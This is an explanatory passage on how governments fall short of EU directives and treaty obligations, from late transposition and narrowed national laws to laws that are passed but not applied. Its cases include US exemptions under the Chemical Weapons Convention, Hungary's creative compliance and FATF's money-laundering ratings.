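In July 2026 the European Commission sent letters of formal notice about fifteen directives whose deadlines had recently passed. All 27 member states received one about the energy performance of buildings, and 23 received one about environmental crime, but only three had failed to transpose new rules on testing plant varieties. According to the country lists in *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, governments had missed the deadline in about 240 of 405 cases (fifteen directives in each of 27 states), or 59%. This count assumes that the 22 states named for a pair of directives on equality bodies were late with both, and it ignores any exemptions that particular states may have.

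More letters followed in September. The Brussels Times reported that all 27 countries received one about pollution from industry and livestock farms, and that only Italy had transposed the rules on hydrogen and low-carbon gas in time. Eighteen countries were late in transposing a directive on the right to have products repaired, and twenty were late with one on human trafficking.

The Commission sends a first letter whenever a government has failed to report complete transposition, even if only one article is missing, as was eventually the case in Ireland. The letters therefore don't show that all 27 governments are refusing to regulate buildings or factories. Such letters are routine. Agence Europe's *European Commission is sending letters of formal notice to 26 Member States* describes a similar round in January 2024, when 26 countries were late with one or more of eleven directives. According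 to the European Commission, two-thirds of infringement cases end after the first letter and about 95% end before the Commission goes to Court.

Events in the months after the letters are more informative. The European Commission's *European single access point omnibus directive* (2026) tracks a law on access to company information that was due on 10 January 2026. By 30 March, eight countries had reported full transposition, five had reported partial transposition and fourteen had reported nothing. The nineteen countries that had not reported full transposition all faced infringement proceedings, although some may have been close to finishing and others may not have started.

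A directive on energy efficiency, which countries had to transpose by October 2025, is more likely to be a lasting failure. The Baltic Times' *European Commission launches infringement procedures against several member states* reported that the Commission had sent letters to every country except Czechia, the only one to have notified complete transposition. Cullen International's *Transposition status of key EU environmental directives* (2026) counted only six countries that had transposed it by June 2026. Several others had transposed parts of it, including seven that had transposed the provisions on data centres. Energy was also the worst area in the Scoreboard, where seven of the fifteen energy directives had yet to be transposed by at least one country.

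Governments also miss deadlines under EU regulations, even though these need no transposition into national law. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission sent first infringement letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over a regulation that keeps products linked to deforestation off the European market. Governments had until 30 December 2023 to name the authorities that would enforce it. Bulgaria had done so for every product except rubber, while the other three had named no authority or had not told the Commission of one. The Commission sent these letters almost three years after the deadline, although it often writes within weeks when a government is late in transposing a directive.

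A first letter from the Commission can take even longer when officials have to read a law to find the fault. EUbusiness' *July 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) includes a first letter to Finland about waste rules that it should have transposed by July 2020. Finland had a law, but the Commission objected to several parts of it, including the provisions on handling hazardous waste. A government that had passed no law would probably have received its first letter in 2020.

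### Has the Commission become too lenient?

Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone (2023), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, found that the European Commission sharply reduced its enforcement against member states after 2004, even as the EU gained members. They attribute this to the Commission's political leaders, who feared that aggressive enforcement was eroding governments' support for new legislation. The Commission proposes EU laws, but it also brings infringement cases against the governments whose votes it needs to pass them. Kelemen and Pavone argue that it cut back on enforcement to protect its legislative role, and came to prefer dialogue to infringement cases.

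The Commission replies that dialogue resolves problems sooner. It often raises a suspected breach with a government before opening a formal case, and Eunews (2026) reports that the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, claimed a success rate of 76% for these talks in 2025. The formal cases that the Commission closed that year had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five years. A formal case therefore wastes time if a few months of talks can produce the same correction.

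The 76% figure does not show that talks work better than formal cases. The European Commission says it uses talks where there is a realistic prospect of a quick solution, so they should succeed more often even if the talks themselves have no effect. The Commission also judges for itself whether talks have succeeded. A fair test would compare similar breaches, some of which went to talks and others straight to a formal letter. Governments may also settle in talks to avoid a formal case. If so, talks would become less effective as formal cases became rarer.

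The Commission opened 552 cases in 2025 and referred 71 to the Court, 20 of them with a request for fines. These totals do not disprove the charge of leniency, because 370 of the new cases were about late transposition, where a missed date is enough to start the procedure. The other 180 or so, fewer than seven for each member state, covered every other kind of breach, from faulty laws to rules that nobody enforces. If the Commission is avoiding conflict with governments, it is more likely to do so in these cases, which require it to judge whether a law is adequate.

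The European Commission opened 92 cases over faulty transposition of single-market directives in the year to November 2025, up from 40 the year before but down from 161 in 2019. Better national laws or less checking could explain the decline since 2019. Infringement databases, including the one Börzel used, cannot show which, because they include a breach only after the Commission has decided to pursue it.

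## National laws that narrow the obligation

A government can pass a law on time that requires less than it promised. In the invented power-press example, parliament limited the law to firms with ten or more workers. A narrowed law is harder to spot than a missing one, and spotting it has no effect unless someone has the right to complain.

### Reservations and declarations

A state can narrow its obligation before it passes any law by attaching a reservation when it joins the treaty. If the rule on power presses came from a treaty, a country could join with a reservation that excluded farm workshops, and its national law could then leave them out. The other parties can object, but an objection often achieves little. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if the objecting state still accepts the treaty as in force between the two countries, the disputed provision does not apply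 between them to the extent of the reservation, so the reserving state gets more or less what it wanted.

A state can also make an interpretive declaration, which states how it understands a term and supposedly leaves the obligation intact. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation by its intended effect, whatever the state calls it, so a declaration that removes part of the obligation counts as a reservation. But another party has to make that argument, and many treaties don't provide a court that can rule on it.

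The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a legislature can work around a ban on reservations. The convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons and admit international inspectors, including to private chemical plants, and Article XXII bans reservations to its articles. The U.S. Senate (1997) consented to ratification subject to a long list of conditions. The first required the president to certify that the United States had told the other members that the Senate kept its right to attach reservations despite Article XXII, although the condition itself made no reservation.

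In other conditions, the Senate interpreted the convention. One stated that nothing in the convention requires or authorises any action that the American constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Most governments would say something similar about their own constitutions, but the quoted phrase makes the United States the judge of how far its own obligation extends. Another declared that the collapse of the Australia Group, an informal forum of states that coordinates export controls on chemicals, would be a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can sometimes use such a change as grounds for leaving a treaty.

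### Definitions, thresholds and exemptions

Once an obligation binds the state, it is usually narrowed in national law, often in the opening sections that define terms and set out whom the law covers. If drafters define a "workshop" as business premises, they exclude a man who runs a press in his garage. Officials can also narrow an obligation when they apply a definition. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit a "plant site". *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker's assessment written four years after the treaty took effect, reports that American officials drew the boundaries of these sites so narrowly that inspectors could not verify the absence of prohibited chemicals, although the companies themselves were generally willing to compromise.

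A numerical threshold excludes the people or activities below it, so its effect depends on what those are. The ten-worker limit leaves out 3,000 of the 5,000 workshops, or 60%. If each small workshop has one press and each larger one has ten, it leaves out only 3,000 of 23,000 presses, or 13%. The small workshops may still account for most of the injuries if nobody there has had safety training. A minister and a critic could therefore cite very different but equally accurate figures for the same exemption. A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay below it, for example by splitting a company of twelve people in two.

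Legislators may instead exempt particular bodies, such as the army's repair depots. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether the army needs such an exemption, because the relevant facts may be secret. Exemptions for national security are common, and some AI instruments that states have adopted contain them. An exemption for a favoured industry is easier to assess, because the industry's owners normally have to argue for it in public. However, they stand to gain more from the exemption than anyone else would lose by it.

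In the EU, the Commission can challenge all of these devices through an infringement procedure. An individual can also bring a case in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what the directive means. The national court must then interpret national law to match the directive, as far as the wording of the national law allows. This might help with a loosely worded definition of "workshop", but probably not with an explicit limit of ten workers. Most other treaties have no equivalent procedure. The other members can complain to the treaty's governing body or stop cooperating, but American and British courts will apply a later national statute even if it plainly conflicts with the treaty.

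### The American chemical weapons law

The U.S. Senate declared that it expected strict compliance from every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". Eighteen months later, Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which contained three exemptions from the inspection system. Congress made these exemptions openly, in a statute, unlike a state that breaks its obligations by hiding weapons.

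Under the first exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. Under the convention, by contrast, only the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop a challenge inspection, which one member can request at any site in another member's territory where it has some evidence of a breach. As Tucker explains, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within twelve hours to stop it.

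The U.S. Code also prohibits sending samples collected during an inspection to laboratories outside American territory. Laboratories in the United States can still analyse them, but other governments then have to trust results produced in the country under inspection. The United States would be unlikely to accept that arrangement from Iran. The ban does have a purpose, since a sample taken to check for nerve agents may also reveal how a company makes its products.

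The third exemption is a pair of thresholds. The convention lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules. Schedule 2 includes weapons ingredients that also have some industrial uses, while companies produce many Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities for ordinary commerce. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals*, nobody has to report a substance, or accept a routine inspection for it, if it contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a 75% mixture of a Schedule 3 chemical therefore doesn't have to report the 750 tonnes of that chemical in it. According to FindLaw's text of the section, the percentage is measured by volume or by weight, whichever is lower, so a mixture that is 82% by weight but 78% by volume is also exempt. In 2000 the convention's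 members agreed on a limit of 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals, compared with 80% in the American law.

Some of the law's other restrictions are easier to defend. If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. This could block an inspection when the evidence is weak, but the convention allows a state to take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The law also keeps inspectors away from financial, pricing and research data "unless required by the Convention". If Congress had added the same words to the three exemptions, the exemptions would not have removed anything the convention required.

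Tucker considers the president's power to refuse inspections the most damaging exemption, even if no president ever uses it, because another country could copy it and the United States would be in a weak position to object. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first four years, so nobody had tested the power in such a case. Tucker reports that the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. If the alternative was a treaty without the United States, the other members may have been better off with the weakened law.

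Tucker wrote in 2001 that India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate the American exemptions. He cites no Russian law, but India's statute supports him. Section 4 of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against the country's national security or economic interests. This covers fewer sites than the American provision, which applies to any facility, but it adds economic grounds for refusal. India passed its act two years after the American one, and most of the Indian act came into force in July 2005. The similarity and timing suggest imitation but do not prove it, because a government that wanted to protect secret sites could have had the same idea independently.

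The United States declared its chemical plants to the OPCW three years late, partly because Congress took so long to pass the law. During those years inspectors could not make routine visits to American chemical companies, so European plants received more of the inspections. In 1999 the European states refused to accept any more until the United States complied, and it submitted its declaration in May 2000. The refusal may have worked, but it also meant fewer inspections in the meantime, and Tucker does not describe any similar action against the three exemptions.

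### Creative compliance in Hungary

A government that loses a dispute over its law can respond by changing only what the complaint covers. *Defying the Commission* (Batory, 2016) examines disputes over the rule of law between the European Commission and France, Hungary and Romania. It argues that these governments used "creative" or "symbolic" compliance, appearing to follow the rules while keeping their original objectives.

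In Hungary, the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution and replace many laws. Two disputes from the following years show how far Hungary met the Commission's demands.

| Dispute | What the Commission objected to | What Hungary changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media law, 2010–11 | A duty of balanced coverage that extended to on-demand services, registration rules, fines for foreign broadcasters and a broad ban on offensive content | Parliament narrowed or removed these provisions in March 2011 | The Media Council, whose members the governing party had chosen, could still fine Hungarian outlets and award licences |
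| Judges' retirement, 2011–13 | A sudden cut in the retirement age from 70 to 62, which the Court of Justice ruled to be age discrimination | Parliament set the age at 65, phased in over ten years, and offered the judges reinstatement or compensation | Successors kept many of the senior posts that the judges had held |

The Commission accepted both sets of changes. In each dispute, its legal complaint was narrower than the political concern. Critics of the media law worried mainly about who controlled the Media Council, and critics of the retirement law worried that the government would choose the judges' replacements. But the Commission treated the second case as a matter of equal treatment at work, so a law that treated older judges fairly was enough to settle it. The same problem arose when Hungary abolished the office of its data protection supervisor before his term ended. The Court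 of Justice ruled in 2014 that this had violated the supervisor's independence, but by then someone else had been running the new authority for more than two years. Nexus Security's *The CJEU affirms that data protection authorities are independent* points out that even the possibility of early dismissal may make a supervisor more cautious.

According to Batory, the Commission might accept a symbolic change so that it can withdraw from a conflict it considers not worth continuing without losing credibility. This works only as long as the lack of practical change is not too visible. She concludes that enforcement, like compliance, is sometimes partly symbolic. Kelemen and Pavone's account of a Commission that avoids conflict with governments is consistent with this explanation.

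A more charitable explanation is that the Commission had few legal powers to demand more. McCarthy (2011) quotes a speaker at a hearing on the Hungarian media law, who argued that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits the Commission to intervene only where a member state is implementing EU legislation. If EU law at the time did not regulate who sat on the Media Council, Hungary breached no clear EU rule by leaving the council's membership unchanged, and the weakness lay in the obligation itself. This is harder to argue in the case of the judges, because the Court had found a breach, and the remedy came too late to restore many of them to their posts.

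In December 2025 the Commission opened a wider case against Hungary. It covers public service media, concentrated media ownership and the allocation of state advertising, according to European Audiovisual Observatory's *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with EMFA and AVMSD*. The European Media Freedom Act, a newer EU regulation, contains the rules on these matters that were missing in 2011. In a separate case, the Court ruled against the Media Council's refusal to grant a broadcasting licence. Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* argues that the council's independence exists "largely on paper", and that the Court and the Commission now pay more attention to the wider context of such breaches.

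As the complaints became harder to satisfy with small changes, Hungary also resisted more openly. Uitz (2021) wrote that "creative resistance and overt defiance" had joined creative compliance. Hernández (2024) used the term "defiant non-compliance" for a deliberate strategy in Hungary and Poland that included ignoring the Commission's warnings and disobeying the Court's rulings. A government that does this gives up the appearance of compliance, so the Commission can no longer settle the case by accepting a cosmetic amendment.

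The EU has also made some of its funding conditional on the rule of law, including an independent judiciary. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary after deciding that Hungary's judicial reforms were sufficient. The European Parliament disagreed and took the Commission to the Court of Justice. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, described the case as still pending in March 2026. Such a lawsuit offers a way to challenge creative compliance that the enforcing body has already accepted.

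### Laws that differ without evading

National laws often differ from EU rules for reasons other than evasion. A 1991 directive required cars to pass a roadworthiness test every two years from their fourth year, but allowed countries to test them earlier or more often. By 2006 only nine of 25 member states had copied the rule literally. Fourteen required an earlier first test and ten a test every year.

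In *Moving beyond (non-)compliance*, Thomann and Zhelyazkova (2017) use "customisation" to describe the changes countries make to EU directives when they transpose them into national law. They studied how 27 member states transposed 31 directives, using reports in which legal experts had compared each provision with the national law. They recorded whether a country had added or removed rules, and whether its version left people more or less freedom than the directive did. National law was stricter than the directive in 63% of cases in environmental policy. In justice and home affairs, where most of the directives concerned refugees and other migrants, it was less restrictive in 74% of cases. Bulgaria, Poland and Hungary, for example, gave adult refugees the same access to general education as their own citizens, which the directive did not require.

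The wording of the directives explains much of this pattern. Environmental directives often set a minimum that countries may exceed, while many asylum provisions barred countries from making conditions harsher for refugees. In both areas, most governments moved in the direction the law allowed. The number of rules is a poor guide to how strict a law is. When countries removed rules from environmental directives, the resulting law was stricter 73% of the time, often because the countries had declined an exemption. For example, one directive on burning waste exempted certain plants from a limit on nitrogen oxides until 2007, but Hungary left the exemption out, so the limit applied there immediately.

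These percentages do not show how common evasion is. The experts did not record every change, and Thomann and Zhelyazkova warn that their cases are not representative. They also excluded provisions too vague for the experts to assess, which may be where a government can most easily narrow an obligation unnoticed. The remaining 37% of environmental cases were not necessarily breaches, since they include laws that were neither stricter nor looser than the directive. Most of the changes the experts reported complied with EU law.

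Thomann and Sager, in *Moving beyond legal compliance*, distinguish between judging implementation by how closely national measures conform to the central rule and judging it by whether they solve the problem the rule was meant to address. By the second standard, a local change may be an improvement, because national officials often know more about conditions in their country than negotiators in Brussels do. But a ministry that wants to protect a favoured industry can make the same argument, so the reader needs a way to judge it.

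A useful test is whether the national law reduces what regulated bodies must do or only changes how they do it. The law should be compared with the international obligation, including any exemptions it permits, rather than with the previous national law, which may have been even weaker. When the Belgian region of Flanders transposed a directive on access to environmental information, it required authorities to appoint "information officers", which changed only how they handled requests. By contrast, the American threshold of 80% means that some chemical companies no longer have to report or accept routine inspections.

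The test also depends on who has the obligation. Easier conditions for refugees don't weaken the rule, because the directive places most of its duties on the state, which then has to do more. The American ban on sending samples abroad is a harder case. It seems to change only where the analysis takes place, but if the purpose of sending samples abroad is to let other countries check the result independently, the ban reduces what the United States must accept.

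A national law might let employers fit the power presses with a light beam instead of a metal guard. If the beam stops the machine when a hand comes near, the law still requires the protection set out in the directive, but a law that accepts a warning sign instead no longer requires that protection.

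## Laws that are passed and not applied

A law that requires a light beam on every power press protects nobody until employers install the beams. In one version of the invented example, the country passed a complete law on time but added no new posts to its inspectorate.

### How a correct law fails in use

An authority that gets no extra funding for a new law has to fit enforcing it in among its existing duties. *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (Falkner, 2010) reports that labour inspectorates in central Europe concentrated on illegal employment and on health and safety, which left other EU labour rules largely outside their usual work.

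Too few inspections also make a fine ineffective. With five inspectors for 5,000 workshops, an employer has a one-in-ten chance of a visit each year. Leaving the guard off saves him about €2,400 a year in lost output and interest. If the fine is €5,000, he would pay an average of €500 a year, so breaking the law is profitable. To remove the profit, parliament would have to raise the fine to €24,000, or the ministry would have to employ 24 inspectors, enough to visit nearly half the workshops each year. Even without these changes, many owners would fit guards because they don't want injured workers or claims for damages.

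Workers can sometimes enforce a law themselves by suing. Falkner found that few did so under the new equality laws in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. Many employees did not know their rights, because neither governments nor civil-society groups had publicised the laws effectively. Others feared losing their jobs. EU rules forbid employers to punish workers who complain, but this did little to reassure people in regions where other jobs were scarce. Those who did sue faced overburdened courts.

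A minister can also informally tell officials to hold back on enforcing a law, without amending it. For example, he can telephone the chief inspector and suggest that other hazards deserve more attention this year. In the inspectorate's annual report, the result would look much like the effect of a staff shortage.

### Labour law in nineteen countries

Gerda Falkner and three colleagues studied how the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004 carried out six labour directives. These covered written information about employment conditions, parental leave, working time, and the protection of pregnant, young and part-time workers. The researchers interviewed ministry officials and checked their accounts with trade unions, employers' organisations and other groups. No single factor explained all 90 cases, so in 2005 they sorted the countries into three groups by how they usually dealt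 with EU rules. They added a fourth group, "dead letters", after studying how four central European countries carried out three directives on working time and discrimination.

| Group | Countries | Writing the directive into national law | Applying the national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Usually on time and correct, even when the rule is unwelcome | Usually effective |
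| Domestic politics | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom | Depends on whether parties and interest groups support the rule | Usually effective |
| Transposition neglect | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal | Officials often do nothing until the Commission intervenes | Mixed |
| Dead letters | Ireland, Italy, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia | Depends on domestic politics | Usually poor |

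The four central European countries transposed directives essentially correctly and more or less on time in 10 of their 12 cases, while the older members did so in fewer than a third of theirs. The directives were not all the same, and the central European governments had a special reason to hurry because they were about to join the EU. A candidate country can pass a law in a few months to satisfy the existing members, but it needs much longer to train judges and build up an inspectorate.

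Falkner considers that a country can apply a law properly only if its authorities coordinate their work, put enough pressure on those who disobey and give people enough information. Among the older members, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain had significant problems with at least one of these. Yet Spain belongs to the domestic politics group, whose members are supposed to apply their laws effectively. The groups are ideal types, so a country need not fit in every respect, but this is a large exception for anyone using them to predict enforcement.

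The evidence that laws are not applied is also better for institutions than for workplaces. Researchers can learn from interviews that an inspectorate lacks staff and that employees are afraid to complain, but not how many employers gave their workers the required rest breaks. Some employers may have done so without any inspection.

### The dispute over the country groups

*In search of the worlds of compliance* (Toshkov, 2007) tested the original three-group typology, which placed Ireland and Italy with the neglectful countries. The first test used the 90 cases from which the groups came. The law-observance countries had transposed 39% of the directives on time, compared with 20% in the domestic politics group and 13% in the neglect group. But the overall pattern of delays did not differ significantly between the groups. If the groups were the same, chance would produce differences this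 large about 30% of the time.

Toshkov then used the European Commission's figures for seven policy areas from 1998 to 2005 to count the directives for which a government had reported no national law by the deadline. The average count per country, policy area and year was 6.1 in the law-observance group, 7.7 in the domestic politics group and 10.1 in the neglect group. The theory predicts this order, although he had moved Ireland and Italy to the domestic politics group for this comparison.

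Other predictions failed. If politics decides each case in the domestic politics group, that group's results should vary more than those of countries that nearly always comply or nearly always neglect their duties. The neglect group varied most. Higher counts tend to vary more anyway, but the domestic politics group did not vary most even when variation was measured relative to each group's average. Toshkov also found no sign that left-wing and right-wing governments in the domestic politics group performed differently, or that having more parties able to block a law mattered.

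Public attitudes did not fit the idea of a law-abiding culture very well either. People in the Nordic countries were the most likely to trust others, but Italians and Greeks agreed most strongly that one should always obey the law.

In a reply with the same main title, *In Search of the Worlds of Compliance*, Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues (2007) argued that the relevant culture is that of the officials who handle EU law, which a survey of the general public does not measure. Italians may say that everyone should obey the law because they see so many people break it. The researchers also objected to the official figures, which put the average delay in their cases at 18.5 months. When they counted only essentially correct laws, the average was 34.8 months.

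Their best argument is that party politics can affect which directives a government delays without changing how many it delays. A left-wing government may quickly pass a directive on parental leave and delay one on liberalising a market, while a right-wing government does the opposite. Both would then have the same number of late directives, and Toshkov's totals would show no effect of politics even though it had decided every case.

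More generally, Falkner and colleagues defend the theory by arguing that the groups describe how governments handle directives, not how well they perform. Long delays in Denmark and Sweden, for example, need not count against the theory, because some of the directives clashed with a tradition of leaving employment conditions to unions and employers, whose agreements did not cover every worker. This defence makes the theory harder to refute. They accept that new case studies could disprove it by finding different procedures, but they also expected the groups' average results to differ across many cases. When Italy performed worse than its group, they pointed to its unusually large coalitions. That may be right, but a theory that needs a separate explanation for each exception is of limited use for predicting what a government will do.

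Toshkov tested only whether governments passed laws on time, so his results provide almost no evidence about dead letters, laws that are passed but not applied. Infringement statistics would not have helped much, since Falkner and colleagues found that the Commission had pursued none of the cases in their study in which a country failed to apply its law.

### Comparing law and practice one provision at a time

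A larger study, *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2016), used reports that the European Commission had ordered from outside experts, mostly consultancies. The researchers selected reports that judged each main provision of a directive separately and explained any faults. For every country and directive, they calculated the share of provisions that national law contained correctly and the share that the country applied correctly. A country that has nine of a directive's ten relevant provisions right in law and six right in practice scores 0.9 for legal compliance and 0.6 for practical compliance.

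The experts examined, for example, the EU rule that when a worker presents evidence of discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In some countries, official court procedures did not include this reversal of the burden of proof, which made it difficult for judges to apply the rule.

One study compared how ten newer EU members in central and eastern Europe and the 15 older members implemented EU directives. It covered national law for 65 directives in 27 countries, on the internal market, the environment, social policy, and justice and home affairs. It covered practice for only 24 of these directives, 14 of them in justice and home affairs. The European Commission had sent the newer members fewer formal warnings about late laws. The two groups did not differ significantly in how correctly their laws transposed the directives, or in how well they applied them in practice,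 except that the older members applied social policy directives better.

Given this result, the earlier finding about dead letters may not extend beyond labour and equality law. Falkner's team had studied only that field, and it was the only one in which Zhelyazkova and colleagues also found that the newer members were worse at applying the rules. But their sample contained only three environmental and three internal-market directives with information on practice, so they could easily have missed a real difference in those fields.

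The gap in social policy appears to come from weak administration. The older members' advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for an international index of government effectiveness, which measures how people perceive the quality of public services and policymaking. The two groups are difficult to compare on this index because the older members' average score was higher than the best score among the newer ones. A second analysis therefore covered only eight newer members and the four older ones with similar scores (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain), and effective administration still predicted better practice.

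In these 12 countries, practice was also better when the prime minister's party supported the EU policy. Zhelyazkova and colleagues suggest that political support matters most in countries with middling administrations, because very weak administrations cannot apply a rule even if the government wants to, and officials in very strong ones apply it whatever the prime minister thinks. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on only 41 cases, and they did not test the very weak and very strong countries separately.

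These results support the managerial view that many governments fail to apply laws because they lack capacity. But a shortage of capacity can also be a political choice. An index for the whole civil service cannot show whether a finance minister refused to fund one inspectorate because the country was poor or because he disliked the inspectorate's work.

### When practice is better than the law

Officials sometimes do more than their national law requires. *When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2018) found that this happened often where national laws fell short of EU directives. It depended on how strongly the public supported the policy, and was a response to incomplete or ambiguous national rules. For example, a law on workshops might not say whether a garage counts as one, and inspectors might check a press in a garage anyway.

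A gap in the law may do less harm than it appears to if officials have some freedom to fill it. They have less freedom when the law is clear but wrong. An inspector who finds an unguarded press in a firm with eight workers can advise the owner to fit a guard, but if the law covers only firms with ten or more, she probably cannot fine him for refusing.

Governments' changes to directives also affect practice, and the effect depends on whether they add rules or make existing ones stricter. Zhelyazkova and Thomann (2021), in *'I did it my way'*, studied 17 directives on migration and justice, social policy and the environment. They sorted 277 cases, each covering one directive in one country, by whether experts had found no major problem in practice, one, or several. The table shows their estimates for laws that differed greatly from the directive.

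| How the national law differs from the directive | Chance of no major problem | Chance of several major problems |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an average of two rules per provision | 74% | 6% |
| Adds an average of two rules per provision | 29% | 49% |
| Much less strict | 23% | 53% |
| Much stricter | 74% | 7% |

Extra rules give officials more to do and can make it unclear which rule applies. Poland and Spain, for example, added three kinds of fine for companies that transport migrants illegally, without making clear when each applied. Stricter rules, however, can remove such doubts. A French law on equal pay went beyond the EU directive by specifying employers' and employees' duties to negotiate over the pay gap.

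Leaving a rule out of national law can make the law broader and easier to apply. A directive on air pollution asked countries to consider whether emissions exceeded a critical level at which they harmed the environment. Latvia left this condition out, so its officials could forbid the pollutants in sensitive areas without continually measuring whether they had reached that level. Omitting a duty to inspect factories would presumably have had the opposite effect, and a count of omitted rules does not distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

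A country can copy a directive into law and still apply it badly. For laws that on balance added nothing and were neither stricter nor laxer, Zhelyazkova and Thomann's simplest model implies that about 56% of cases had no major problem in practice, 26% had one and 18% had several. They also found that countries with more correct laws were less likely to have several problems, and that problems were more likely when more ministers were involved in transposing the directive.

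These results are associations, and the information about both law and practice came from the experts' reports. An expert who found a national law confusing may have expected problems in practice and looked harder for them. Governments that write strict laws may also be more determined to enforce them, although the results held after controlling for each government's general support for the EU and the quality of its administration.

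### Mock compliance in banking

A government may prefer not to apply a law even when its officials are capable of doing so. Andrew Walter calls this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, foreign lenders and investors pressed governments in the region to adopt international standards for banks. Walter argues that governments are most likely to adopt a standard without applying it when outsiders demand its adoption, applying it would impose high costs on domestic firms, and outsiders cannot easily see whether it is applied.

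Supervision of lending fits these conditions, as a hypothetical example shows. A bank has lent $1,000 million and has capital of $80 million, exactly the 8% that the law requires. A property developer who owes it $100 million stops paying. Under the new rules, the bank must record half of that loan as a loss, which reduces its capital to $30 million, or about 3% of its remaining loans. Its owners must then find about $46 million in new capital or cut lending sharply.

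The supervisor can spare them by letting the bank lend the developer enough to pay the interest on his old loan. The bank's books now show a borrower who pays on time, and its reported capital stays at 8%. A foreign investor who read the law and the bank's accounts would find that both meet the international standard. To discover the loss, she would have to see the loan file, which banks normally keep confidential.

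Passing a banking law without applying it matches the case in the earlier cost-benefit model where adoption brings a large benefit and detection is unlikely. Foreign lenders reward the new law at once, while the cost of applying it would fall on bank owners, who may have influence over ministers.

Supervisors can also have a legitimate reason not to enforce the rules. If every bank had to recognise its losses during a crisis, some that might have recovered would fail, and depositors could panic. A supervisor might approve the same new loan to the developer whether the aim was to protect depositors or a minister's friends, so the motive may not be clear even from the loan file.

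## How the gap between law and practice is measured

To assess whether a government applies its laws, assessors need evidence beyond the text of the laws, and each source of that evidence misses something. The table uses the example of the invented country with the power presses, where the government wants a better score but does not want to make anyone fit a guard.

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses | How the government can improve its score |
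|---|---|---|---|
| The labour ministry's report on itself | Problems that officials know about and will admit | Problems they overlook or prefer to hide | Choose a higher mark |
| A comparison of the national law with the commitment | A missing law, or an exemption for small firms | An inspectorate with too few staff | Copy the international text into a statute |
| A visit by foreign officials or experts | Unfilled posts, and fines that nobody collects | Workshops the visitors do not see, and what happens after they leave | Announce plans and train witnesses shortly before the visit |
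| An independent count of unguarded presses or injured hands | Whether the workshops have become safer | Why they have or have not | Restrict access to workshops or hospital records |

### Two ratings for money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty, but about 205 jurisdictions have made a political commitment to implement them. Experts from other governments visit each jurisdiction and write a "mutual evaluation". The team that visited Canada in November 2025 held over 80 sessions in three weeks and interviewed roughly 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026).

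A country receives 40 ratings for the technical compliance of its laws, regulations and institutions, one for each Recommendation. It receives another 11 for effectiveness, one for each result that a working system should achieve, such as confiscating the proceeds of crime.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance | Compliant (no shortcomings) or largely compliant (minor shortcomings) | Partially compliant (moderate shortcomings) or non-compliant (major shortcomings) |
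| Effectiveness | High (minor improvements needed) or substantial (moderate improvements needed) | Moderate (major improvements needed) or low (fundamental improvements needed) |

Countries do much worse on practice than on law, even though the pass mark for practice is more forgiving, at least in its wording. In its first public summary of the results, covering 120 jurisdictions, FATF (2022) reported a pass rate of 76% for technical compliance and 21% for effectiveness. The text describes the 76% as a share of countries, but a note to the chart suggests that both figures are averages across all the ratings.

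Countries do worse than this, in both law and practice, at identifying beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company. About 52% of the jurisdictions had adequate laws on this, and 9% applied them effectively. Only 3% did well at getting banks, lawyers, estate agents and other private businesses to guard against money laundering.

Part of the difference between 76% and 21% comes from how FATF compiles the figures. After an evaluation, a country can report new laws and have its technical ratings raised, but nobody re-rates its effectiveness until the next full evaluation. The summary therefore compares recent laws with older practice. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Key findings of the Basel AML Index 2025* (2025) estimates that average technical compliance rose by 12 percentage points between the evaluations and the later updates. The institute scores the ratings differently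 from FATF, so the 12 points cannot simply be subtracted from the gap, but an adjustment of about that size would leave most of it.

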